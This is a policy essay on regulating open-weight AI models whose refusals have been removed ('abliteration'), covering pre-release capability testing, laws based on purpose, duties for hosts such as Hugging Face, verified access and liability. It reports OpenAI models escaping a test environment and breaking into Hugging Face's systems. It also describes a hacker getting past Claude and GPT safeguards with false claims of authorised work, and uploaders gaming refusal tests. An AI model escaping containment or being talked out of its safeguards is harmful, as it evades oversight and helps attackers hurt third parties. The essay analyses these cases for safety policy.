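A month before Z.ai's announcement, the American AI industry had argued publicly about whether to restrict open weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and some officials wanted to act against Chinese models. On 24 July, 77 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Perplexity, published a letter defending open weights. Google and OpenAI, which both sell closed models, abstained at first but later signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

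The letter's signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of its weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need tools as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask the government for shared tools for evaluating models and more computing power for researchers, and warn that premature restrictions could push innovation abroad.

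Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later. He opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against the large-scale copying of models through their outputs, and mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed. He would exempt less capable models from startups and universities.

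Anthropic and the signatories disagree most sharply about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when things go well. The letter's argument is stronger for hacking, where a defender who finds a flaw first can often fix it.

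An incident that same month supports the letter on that point. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes how OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, safeguards stopped the leading American models from helping, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2. The firm concludes that safeguards imposed by a supplier mainly restrict people who follow the rules. That is too strong as a general claim, since many casual users give up when a model refuses, but the safeguards clearly hindered a legitimate user in an emergency.

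Both sides have money at stake. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, sells the chips that people need to run open-weight models. Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's exemption for small developers the right structure, but adds that AI labs shouldn't set the thresholds alone. These commercial interests are a reason to check each side's claims, and testing what a model can do is a good way to do so.

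The two positions are also closer than they seemed in the argument. The signatories object to restricting models before there is evidence of danger, and Amodei wants test results to determine whether a model is too dangerous to release. They might still disagree about who runs the tests and what counts as passing.

### Testing a model as if its refusals were gone

Suppose the law required a test before anyone could publish the weights of a highly capable model. The developer would notify the regulator and give it a copy of the model. Testers would remove the model's refusals, retrain it and give it a search tool, then measure how much additional help it gave with mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks.

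If the result was below a set limit, the developer could publish the weights without restricting what users did to the refusals. If it was above the limit, the developer could remove some of the dangerous capability and try again, or offer the model only through a service with safeguards. If the danger was hacking, the developer could also wait while maintainers fixed the flaws.

Here is an invented example with a limit of 30% of the dangerous tasks in a test.

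| Model | Tasks solved with refusals intact | Tasks solved with refusals removed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 15% | Publish the weights |
| B | 1% | 60% | Keep the weights closed |

Testing the models with their refusals removed correctly ranks B as more dangerous than A, because B has a dangerous capability and A has little ability to cause harm. A regulator who tested only the intact models would think B was safer, because it refuses almost everything.

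Once A is public, a historian can decensor it with even a crude abliteration tool. Even if she accidentally removes every safety refusal, her version should solve about 15% of the dangerous tasks, a level the regulator has already accepted. Someone who removes the safeguards on purpose gets much the same model. The regulator therefore doesn't need to inspect altered files, guess at people's motives, track down anonymous uploaders, or decide whether advice on getting round internet controls is political speech or help with hacking.

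The test doesn't measure political answers, so how much a model censors them doesn't affect whether its developer passes. This matters because a government that approves models before release could use that power for political ends, as China already does with its security assessments. An American or European law should therefore list the capabilities that testers may measure, so that officials can't add political opinions later.

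Testing capability also avoids relying on refusals, which a clever user can get around. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, after telling them he was doing authorised security work. The models flagged a total of ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he reworded the request and continued. Testing how often those models refused openly criminal requests would have been misleading about how much they would help him.

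### What the test could miss

The weakest point in this argument is the assumption that an altered model can do no more than the testers got it to do. Someone may find a better method a year later, or connect the model to tools that didn't exist when the regulator approved it. A regulator could allow for this by setting the limit well below the level it considers dangerous, but it would then block some harmless models.

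Modifiers can add new abilities as well as remove refusals. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro far better at hacking than Kimi K3 largely by training the same model further, and Z.ai likewise built GLM-5.3 on the base model it had used for GLM-5.2. If another company had done this to a public model that had passed the test, people could have learned little about the new version from the original result.

The law would therefore need a second test for modifiers who add a lot of capability. The EU's one-third threshold is meant for them, but Moonshot's and Z.ai's results suggest that a model can become much more dangerous without being retrained from scratch. A lower threshold for training on hacking or weapons biology would target these modifiers more precisely. It would not apply to someone who trained a model on political history or only suppressed its refusals.

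The test would also do little about harassment, fraud or other everyday misuse. Nearly every capable model can write a threatening message once its refusals are removed, so a regulator that failed models for this would have to ban open weights altogether. Developers should keep training their models to refuse such requests, since refusals stop some people, but this rule wouldn't require those refusals for publication.

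### Who pays for the testing

Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 cost Anthropic only thousands of dollars. Testing the model afterwards costs more, because testers have to run it through long, difficult tasks many times and need experts in biology and security to judge the results.

The government may not have enough people to test models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that pre-release testing is only as effective as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. It suggests that with about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. There would be more labs to test if the law also covered Chinese developers of open-weight models.

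Slow testing would especially hurt open-weight developers. Their models already trail the best closed ones by several months, so a three-month queue could make a new release much less valuable. To keep small developers out of the queue, the regulator could decide which models need a full examination based on the computing power used to train them and a quick set of automated tests. Most models from universities and startups would not need the full examination.

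The testing itself can be dangerous. According to Mishcon de Reya, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested for hacking ability, and OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test. OpenAI didn't identify the problem for around ten days. A law requiring testers to remove refusals from many models would create many more chances for accidents like this, so the testers would need close human supervision and systems with no route to the internet.

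The biggest drawback is that some models would stay closed. People can decensor a model only if they can get its weights, so a historian could alter model A but would never receive model B. She would have to accept whatever political restrictions model B's developer imposed, or use a less capable model. Keeping a model closed seems justified when the danger is biological weapons, because one attack could kill a great many people. It is harder to justify when the danger is hacking, because the same ability helps people repair software and delaying the release would often be enough.

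### Getting foreign developers to take part

A test that applied only to American developers would miss the Chinese companies that publish most of the capable open-weight models. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that "even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board". He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing them.

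The EU can put some pressure on foreign developers, because the AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. But a developer can avoid the Act's duties by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution. A company that then builds the model into a product for European customers may have to take on the provider's duties. A fine would have little effect on a developer with no business in Europe. An individual in the EU could also still download the weights from a site outside the EU.

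Chinese companies have sometimes cooperated when no law required it. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights came out, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, and Moonshot removed security material from K3.1 Pro's training. These steps make a shared test more plausible than it would have seemed a few years ago. But each company decided for itself how far to go, and none let a foreign government decide whether it could publish its model.

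China could accept such a test without giving up its own censorship. A Chinese developer could train its model to refuse questions about Tiananmen, as Chinese law requires, and the model could still pass an international test for weapons and hacking. A user in Japan or the US could then download it and remove the political refusals. The Chinese government might dislike this, but people already do it with DeepSeek's models, and Chinese companies still publish weights.

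If China refused, an American test would still keep the most dangerous American models from becoming public. American testers could also download the weights of a newly published Chinese model and tell defenders what it could do with its refusals removed. But American developers would face a restriction that their main competitors didn't, and the rest of the world would depend even more on models trained under Chinese political rules.

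## Can rules aimed at purpose and distribution tell them apart?

Testing before release can't help with capable models that are already public, or with developers who refuse to take part. In those cases, governments could regulate the people who publish altered copies and the hosts that distribute them. These rules would be based on the purpose for which someone made, advertised or shared a model, regardless of how they altered it. They would work against a seller who openly offers a model for hacking, but would work badly if the seller offered the same file for "research", unless the host also checked how the model behaves.

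For decades, legislators have used purpose to regulate tools that have both lawful and criminal uses, so the approach has a record to judge it by.

### Tools that break copy protection

Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, bans the supply of tools that bypass copy protection. The ban applies if the maker designed the tool primarily for that purpose, if the tool has little commercially significant use for anything else, or if the supplier markets it for that purpose. Supplying a tool with little other use is therefore illegal even if the supplier never advertises it as a way to bypass copy protection.

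The ban has stopped businesses more reliably than it has stopped copying. In 2000 a federal court ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to take down DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, and in 2004 another court stopped 321 Studios from selling DVD-copying software. The company closed, but people kept sharing DeCSS. The ban also frightened researchers. In 2001 the recording industry warned a team led by Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten that presenting a paper on weaknesses in music copy protection could expose them to legal action. They withdrew the paper and presented it months later, after the industry backed down.

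The law has exemptions for encryption research and security testing. To decide whether encryption research qualifies, a court considers the researcher's training, how they shared the results and whether they told the copyright owner. The Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions every three years, but these cover only people who break the protection themselves, not people who supply the tools. An equivalent rule for AI would let a historian remove the censorship from her own copy of a model but not share that copy with her students.

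In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused a temporary exemption for people studying bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI systems. The Copyright Office had advised against it because it thought the researchers' main obstacles were companies' terms of service and the threat of losing their accounts, which an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't remove. Someone who runs a private copy of open weights doesn't face those obstacles.

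Section 1201 probably doesn't stop anyone from removing a refusal, because a refusal isn't normally a lock on a copyrighted work. A new law that copied its three grounds would also work less well than Section 1201 did for DVDs, because DeCSS had one function, while a model without refusals can still write code, translate letters and summarise reports. The ground covering tools with few other uses would rarely apply, so a court would have to rely on what the modifier intended or advertised.

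### Hacking tools

Hacking tools are a closer parallel, since security professionals and criminals often use the same programs. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that more than 70 countries have joined, requires governments to outlaw supplying a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences when the supplier intends someone to use it for such an offence. The article excludes authorised testing and the protection of computer systems. Its drafters rejected a ban on every program criminals might use, which would have covered ordinary security software. They also rejected a ban limited to programs with no lawful use, which prosecutors could rarely have enforced.

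Britain went further in 2006, when Parliament added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act. Under that section, a person commits an offence by supplying a program they believe someone is likely to use for hacking, even if they don't want that to happen. Security researchers objected that the maker of any popular testing tool knows it has some criminal users. Under their guidance, prosecutors should therefore consider whether the developer made the program solely for crime, whether it sells through legitimate channels and how widely people use it lawfully.

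The clearest British cases involve people who served criminals directly. In 2018 a court jailed Goncalo Esteves for two years after he ran a website where criminals could check whether antivirus programs would detect their malware. After Germany passed its equivalent law in 2007, some security groups removed their tools from German websites. Only in 2009 did the Constitutional Court establish that a program isn't illegal merely because it is suitable for hacking.

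The British wording would be hard to apply to a public upload. Suppose 5,000 people download an altered model, and each has a 0.1% chance of being a criminal. The chance that at least one of them is a criminal is over 99%. If "likely" refers to the whole group, almost everyone who uploads a popular model risks prosecution, including the historian. If it refers to each downloader, almost no uploader would be at risk. A law on altered models would have to state which meaning applies.

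### AI tools for abuse images

Britain's newest purpose tests apply to AI directly. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a thing "made or adapted" for creating images of child sexual abuse. A "thing" includes a program or electronic information, so the offence can cover model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. A person accused of possession or supply has a defence if they didn't know what the thing was and had no reason to suspect it. Other defences cover criminal investigations, the security services and the regulator Ofcom. The section did not come into force when the Act passed.

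Parliament could ban mere possession because hardly anyone outside law enforcement has a good reason to own such a tool. But plenty of people want a model that will discuss both Tiananmen and nerve agents because they want to ask about Tiananmen, and a possession offence would treat them like criminals.

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is a better pattern. It covers tools for creating fake intimate images of people and has been in force since 29 June 2026. A tool counts as supplied for that use if a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would think it was. The supplier has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from creating such images without consent. The offence has almost no enforcement record yet. The Home Office did not publish its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until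 15 October.

A similar offence for models that help with weapons or hacking could separate the two kinds of alteration fairly well. A modifier who removed political censorship, tested the model and found that it still refused dangerous requests could offer the test as evidence of reasonable steps. Someone who suppressed every refusal and published the model untested would have no such evidence. The court would judge the care each modifier took, which is easier to prove than intent. A modifier working anonymously from another country could still ignore the law.

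### A control that ignored purpose

One cautionary example comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls. In December 2013 its members agreed to control exports connected with "intrusion software", mainly because European companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined it technically, as software that evaded monitoring tools or defeated a computer's protections, and then extracted data or made a program run instructions from outside. The control applied to systems for creating, delivering or operating such software and to the technology for developing it.

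That description covered much honest security work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a working attack to prove it, then explains it to a colleague or a software company abroad. Read literally, the description could require an export licence for that explanation. When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and did not put the proposal into effect. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan the same year because of the legal complexity.

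In December 2017 the members narrowed the control. They exempted technology that people exchange to report vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and they limited part of the software control to tools for commanding intrusion software remotely. The original control had some use, since Italy withdrew the spyware company Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. But Hacking Team was an identifiable business with contracts and customers, while the researchers who had to worry about licences were mostly sharing knowledge.

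A ban on abliteration would repeat the 2013 mistake, because it would define the offence by a technique that historians and attackers both use. A rule on altered models could instead name the protected activity, as the 2017 exemptions did. It could protect changes to a model's answers about history, governments and political figures, provided that the modifier didn't also remove safeguards against dangerous use.

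### What Hugging Face permits

Hugging Face already has a purpose test for the models it hosts. Its content policy, as archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". This is close to the Budapest Convention's test of design and has the same gap, because someone who removes a model's refusals hasn't necessarily designed it for attacks.

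Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an investigation for the news site Transformer, that the platform had more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or similar in July. In early October, Hugging Face removed one whose name openly advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader still offers another stripped version of the same model under a milder name, which they say refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other uploaders still advertise models for offensive hacking, and the makers of one claim to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

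The milder name shows how easily an uploader can get past a test that relies on labels. But Hugging Face also left up models whose labels seem to break its policy, and a better definition wouldn't fix that. Stokel-Walker thinks this matters more now that Nvidia has bought the platform.

Moderators can consider more than a model's name. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a model for generating videos of a young actress. The model's file name didn't mention pornography, but its uploader kept it in a folder with many models that were clearly for pornographic use. A moderator who considered all the circumstances, as section 99 requires, would easily have recognised its purpose. A stripped language model is much harder to judge if it has a plain name and the files stored with it don't indicate its purpose.

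People close to the technique disagree about whether hosts should carry such models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular program for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more. Weidmann calls all safety training "censorship", so he doesn't accept the distinction between political refusals and safeguards. Speaking to NPR, he objected that very few companies decide what is acceptable, and warned that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". He is working to keep his program available if hosts take altered models down.

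Weidmann's worry about power is a good argument against letting a few companies or governments control political answers. It is a much weaker argument against restricting answers about mass-casualty weapons, because wider access gives more people the means to kill. He is right that removing refusals doesn't give a model a criminal purpose, but the harm a model can do depends on what it is able to answer. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped lay the scientific basis for abliteration, was less certain than Weidmann and told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

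Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, also makes the argument from friction. He accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but thinks that offering the modified model to everyone is a different matter. He calls the platform "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

Removing files from one host can also send them to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people after it changed its policy in May 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found many of them on Hugging Face. If all 5,000 models in the title came from Civitai, about a tenth of the deleted models had moved there. Others may have gone elsewhere, but the figure suggests that removing a model from one site can make it harder to find even when copies survive.

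### Duties for hosts

Australia has gone further than most countries in giving hosts legal duties. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, included "model distribution platforms" as a category in its 2024 industry standard for websites and other internet services. The category covers services whose purposes include making machine learning models available and that let users upload them. A host must require its account holders to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that an uploaded model will generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. If the host learns that someone in Australia has used a model to generate either kind of material, it must take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model. The standard applies to foreign hosts as far as they serve people in Australia.

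The definition of pro-terror material includes instructions for a terrorist act but excludes anything that is reasonably part of public discussion, debate, entertainment or satire. It also relies on Australian criminal law to define a terrorist act. A host can therefore carry a model that discusses Uyghur independence, even if the Chinese government calls the movement terrorist. This protection is more useful for decensoring than a general promise to respect free speech.

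The duties have already led Hugging Face to change its rules. eSafety announced in November 2025 that the company had revised its terms after warnings that Australians were misusing models from the platform. A host that breaks the standard risks penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Under Hugging Face's policy, as archived by ConductAtlas in August 2026, users must take the required steps "before uploading any content". Someone who removes all of a language model's refusals, including refusals to give instructions for terrorist attacks, would struggle to show that they had complied. Yet thousands of such models were on the platform in July 2026, so the new term has had a limited effect on text models.

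The Australian rules are also narrower than the regulator first intended. eSafety's *Fact sheet* (2024) explains that the regulator dropped several proposed duties for model hosts, including a duty to invest in safety technology, after feedback that some were disproportionate and infeasible. The definition also led to a dispute about purpose. In a letter published in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), GitHub, a site where programmers share code, denied that it was a model distribution platform, pointing out that it blocks ordinary uploads above 100 mebibytes while models usually take up several gibibytes. But a program that removes refusals can fit well within that limit. A rule that applied only to hosts of altered models would still let people get the program from a code-sharing site and alter the model themselves.

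Britain relies more on hosts acting once they know about illegal material. Under both new offences, a host isn't guilty of storing an illegal tool if it didn't know what the user had uploaded and removed the tool promptly once it knew. Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026) records a proposed House of Lords amendment that would have made online services assess the risk of people using them to create abuse images, but Section 72 contains no such duty. A host therefore has a reason to act on complaints but less reason to look for problems nobody has reported.

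A duty to act on complaints works when a model's page openly describes it as an abuse-image generator, because anyone who sees the page can report it. But few visitors could tell whether a model labelled "uncensored" has lost only its political refusals. Hugging Face acknowledges more generally, in *Announcing our new Community Policy*, that the risks of models need more in-depth analysis than those of static content.

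### Selling access to a stripped model

Hobbyists give away models with safeguards removed, and some businesses now sell them. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a startup in Palo Alto that removed many of GLM-5.3's safeguards and launched the result at the end of August, the same month Z.ai released the original. The company advertises the model for "offensive cyber, red teaming, and agent testing work" that other models refuse. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

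There is demand for this, as many customers complained when Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. But the startup's advertisement combines defensive work with "offensive cyber", which could mean authorised or criminal attacks. A prosecutor using the Budapest test would have to prove that the company meant customers to commit crimes, and its stated purpose is evidence against that. What the company knows about its customers would be much better evidence of its intent than the slogan.

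The company told Wright that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. It evidently thinks some refusals are worth keeping, so it can't argue that a model without the usual restrictions must answer everything. If it can keep those refusals, it could presumably try to keep refusals to help with biological weapons too.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities "without any regulation". An investor whom Wright quotes expects a grey market in similar services. But a commercial service is easier to regulate than an anonymous upload, because it has an address, takes payments and runs the model on computers it controls or rents. It can check who its customers are, keep records and cut off a customer's access. A government could require any company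 that sells access to a highly capable model without safeguards to do all this, much as states make pharmacies keep records of dangerous drugs. Strict rules for companies would push some customers towards free downloads, though only those with the hardware to run them.

### One file with four labels

Suppose someone crudely abliterates a capable open-weight model. The modified model will discuss Tiananmen and also help plan a break-in at a power company. They then upload the same file four times, each time with a different description.

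| Label | Judged by the label | Judged by all the circumstances | Judged by the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political research | Allowed | Allowed if the uploader's other work fits the label | Fails, because the safety refusals are gone |
| General use | Allowed | Depends on where the uploader promotes it | Fails |
| Security testing | Probably allowed | Depends on who gets access | Fails, but could be suitable for verified professionals |
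| Offensive hacking | Removed | Removed, unless access is limited to authorised testing | Fails |

A test based on labels catches only the last upload, and its owner can upload the file again the next day as a "general use" model. The host could recognise an identical file by its digital fingerprint, but changing even one weight slightly gives the file a new fingerprint.

Looking at all the circumstances helps identify careless criminals. If an uploader calls a model a research tool but promotes it on a forum for ransomware gangs, the promotion is evidence against them. So is training the model on examples of successful attacks, which aren't needed to make it answer honestly about 1989. This approach also protects the historian, who can point to her publications and students. But it takes time, and a platform with thousands of stripped models can't investigate every uploader as a court would.

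Knowing an uploader's purpose isn't enough to decide whether the file should stay up. Suppose the historian made the "political research" upload and described it honestly. She deserves no punishment, but a criminal who downloads her file gets the same help as from the version labelled for hacking. Purpose is therefore a good basis for deciding whom to prosecute, but not for deciding which files a host should distribute. Whether she should pay for harm that someone else causes with her file is a question of civil liability.

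### Asking hosts to check behaviour

A host could instead require evidence that an altered model still refuses dangerous requests. The uploader would submit test results, or the host would run the tests itself. Nobody would have to judge the uploader's motives or classify political answers, because the tests would cover only dangerous requests.

A host could easily detect the most extreme cases, even with an imprecise test. Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, reports that Anthropic's abliterated GLM-5.3 scored 3%, 2% and 12% on three public refusal tests, down from about 90%.

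Suppose a rule requires an altered model to keep at least 95% of the original's safety refusals. Anthropic's version of GLM-5.3 kept between about 2% and 13%, so it would fail. García-Ferrero and colleagues' best adjustment of the large Qwen model kept all 99 refusals, so it would pass if someone could make the same change permanent. Their two small models, which kept about 80% and 56%, would fail. Someone whose model failed could add safety training, as Microsoft did with its version of DeepSeek-R1, and submit the model again.

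A large host could afford the computing. Sending 100 requests to each of 6,500 models would produce 650,000 answers. If the answers average 500 tokens and cost a dollar per million tokens to generate, the total is about $325. Loading thousands of separate models would cost much more, as would grading the answers properly. The host couldn't limit the tests to models tagged "uncensored", because uploaders would drop the tag. It could start with altered models that pass a certain number of downloads, since a file that nobody downloads does little harm.

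Uploaders could cheat by training a model to refuse only the public test questions. The host would need its own unpublished questions, which it would have to replace regularly. Some of the questions should include a plausible cover story, such as a claim to be a researcher.

A rule that compares an altered model with its original could also pass a model that helps with harmful requests, if the original refused almost none of them, as DeepSeek-R1 did in one test. Base models would pass for the same reason, because they have had no refusal training. A minimum refusal rate for all models would solve this, but it would also remove base models that researchers need and many small models that couldn't help anyone build a weapon. The requirement makes most sense for models with a dangerous capability, which testers would have to measure separately. If governments required a capability test before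 release, few such models would become public in those countries, and the hosts' checks would mainly apply to models from developers not subject to the test.

A host also cannot control what happens after a download. Someone can take a decensored model that passed every test and strip its safeguards, which takes little money or skill if the model is small. But with the host's check in place, a casual user looking for honest political answers would still find a model with its safeguards intact, and someone looking for a large model without safeguards would have to make one or search elsewhere.

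### Access for verified professionals

Some security testers and police officers need models that would fail the host's check. The host could reserve those models for people whose identity and work it has verified. This would also make the "security testing" label easier to check, because uploaders who use it as a disguise would lose most of their audience, while those who really intend a model for professionals would lose little.

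On one of the pages Stokel-Walker found, users have to accept conditions before they can reach the files, but a criminal can accept them as easily as anyone else. Verifying users would mean confirming their identity and asking for some evidence of their work, such as an employer, a contract to test a particular system or a history of reporting flaws responsibly. The factors in US copyright law's exemption for encryption research are a reasonable starting point, especially a person's training and how they share results.

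Letting verified users download the weights is much riskier than letting them use the model only through a service. Suppose 500 people download a stripped model and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, through carelessness, theft or malice. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 92%, and one leak is enough to make the model public. If the same 500 people use it through a service, a stolen password gives a thief access only until the service notices and closes the account. For the most capable models, verified access should usually mean access to a service. But testers who work on confidential systems may not want to send their data to an outside company, so some would need to run the model on isolated computers under contract.

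Weidmann's objection is strongest here. Large security firms would pass the checks easily, but a self-taught researcher or a volunteer maintaining open-source software might not. Hosts could reduce the unfairness by accepting references from established software projects and letting people appeal. They could also keep the group of restricted models small, since many defenders can probably do their work with an intact model.

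Nobody should have to prove their identity to get a model that has only had its political censorship removed. A student from China who wants to read about Tiananmen has good reason not to give a foreign company their name and passport number, because a leaked list of such users could endanger them or their families. If a host can confirm that an altered model still has its safety refusals, it can let people get the model anonymously and require identity checks only for models that have lost theirs.

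## Who should pay when an altered model causes harm?

The person who uses an altered model to hurt someone should pay first, but victims often won't be able to find that person or recover much money. They will then seek compensation from whoever altered, developed or hosted the model. Under existing American law, a modifier who carelessly removed safety refusals probably faces a greater risk of liability than the original developer, and a host that only stored the file is probably immune. The EU's stricter product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, exempt free software shared non-commercially.

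Suppose a company publishes the weights of a capable model. The historian wants it to discuss Tiananmen, so she makes a crude edit that removes its safety refusals along with its political ones. She uploads the result to a popular host without testing it. A stranger downloads her version and openly asks for help attacking a hospital, and it gives help that the original model would have refused. The attack shuts down the hospital's computers for a week, costing it $30 million, and a patient dies.

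### What the victims would have to prove

The hospital and the patient's family could sue for negligence, which means causing foreseeable harm by failing to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a $500 safety test would have persuaded the historian not to upload the file, and the upload added a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $30 million attack. The expected loss is $3,000, six times the price of the test, so a court could find her careless for skipping it.

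The victims also have to show that her carelessness made a difference. The user's conversation with the model may exist only on his own computer. Even if investigators find it, the historian could argue that the user would have succeeded with the unaltered model by rewording his request. That is plausible, since the unaltered GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's attack tasks that didn't mention a malicious purpose.

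Another obstacle is that a criminal acted deliberately after the historian's upload and before the patient's death. Courts often treat such an act as the real cause of the harm, but they usually make an exception if the risk of that kind of crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock can't always escape liability by blaming the burglar. Safety refusals are meant to stop malicious users, so someone who carelessly removes them can't easily claim that a malicious user was unexpected.

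Under strict liability in American product law, a business that sells a defective product may have to pay for the harm it causes even if the business was careful. But if the alleged defect is in the design, many states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which reintroduces much of the dispute over whether the business was careful. Courts also have not settled when software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over its app's design, but not over the ideas the app expressed.

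### The user and the historian

The user's liability is the easiest to decide because he meant to attack the hospital. He owes the victims for all the harm, but few criminals have $30 million to pay them.

A court would ask what a careful person in the historian's position would have known and done. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety research group, reported that a free program could strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. According to the law firm Akerman's alert about the investigation, the program's maker says people have used it to produce over 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads between them. After that publicity, she would struggle to claim she didn't know that suppressing refusals could affect how a model responds to dangerous requests.

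Her good motive wouldn't help much, because negligence is mostly about conduct. She could have tested the file or shared it only with her students. If nobody had found a way to remove that model's censorship without also removing its safeguards, she could say she had no safer way to get honest answers. That would be a good excuse for editing her own copy but a weaker one for offering it to everybody.

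She has other, better defences. Many states don't let people recover purely financial losses from a stranger in a negligence claim, so the family might have a stronger case than the hospital. A judge might also decide that a hobbyist who gives away a file owes no legal duty to the people a criminal might attack with it. That argument would be harder for a company that sold the same altered model to make, and victims could also try a product liability claim against it.

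### The developer and the removable guard

A developer can hardly claim to be surprised when someone alters its model. Akerman reports that Google called the removal of refusals "a known technical challenge facing all open models", and that the maker of a program that removes them said he had stripped the guardrails from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to find out how dangerous other people could make it. That test is good evidence of care, but it also proves that OpenAI foresaw the alteration.

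Foreseeing an alteration doesn't automatically make a manufacturer liable for it. In 1980, New York's highest court ruled on a case in which a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine and a worker was hurt. It held that the manufacturer wasn't responsible because someone else had made a safe machine unsafe, even if the change was foreseeable. In 1998 the same court decided, in a case about a meat grinder whose guard somebody had removed, that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about using a machine in that state. Other states are more willing to hold manufacturers responsible for alterations they could foresee, so the hospital's chances would depend partly on where it sued.

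A warning on an altered model would do little good anyway, because the person reading it may be the attacker. In the meat grinder case, a warning might have protected the worker.

Fertiliser is another comparison, because criminals can turn it into a bomb. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the building's owner sued fertiliser makers, arguing that they could have sold a less explosive formula. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, partly because the makers could not reasonably have foreseen what the bombers did. An AI developer would have much more trouble arguing that misuse was unforeseeable when thousands of stripped models are publicly available.

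The developer's best argument may be that it had no reasonable alternative design, but the strength of that argument depends on the kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues kept much hazardous biology out of small models by filtering the training data, so a developer that didn't try this could look careless after a biological attack. The alternative is less obvious in the hospital case, because Moonshot's removal of security data made Kimi K3.1 Pro only somewhat worse at hacking. The victims would probably have to argue that the company should have delayed releasing the weights or never published them.

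That argument would be strong against a company that had tested its model only with the refusals intact, but weaker against one that had removed them, measured what the model could do and found little danger. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends that Congress base developers' obligations partly on whether a harm can be contained and remedied. Under that approach, a company releasing weights it can never recall should have to check more before release than one that can quickly correct a closed model.

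### The host

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A host that only stored the historian's file would argue that her weights are such information. It would have a good chance, though the drafters were thinking of posts and web pages, which differ from a file that can be used to plan an attack. Courts have applied the immunity even to services that ignored complaints, whereas Britain's abuse-image offences don't protect hosts that do that.

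Running the altered model as a service is legally riskier for a host than offering it for download, because the host's own computers generate the harmful answers. Charging for the model could also add to the host's risk. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a defective laptop battery that another company sold on its site, and that section 230 didn't prevent the claim. But Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it, so it was much more involved in the sale than a host is when someone downloads a free file.

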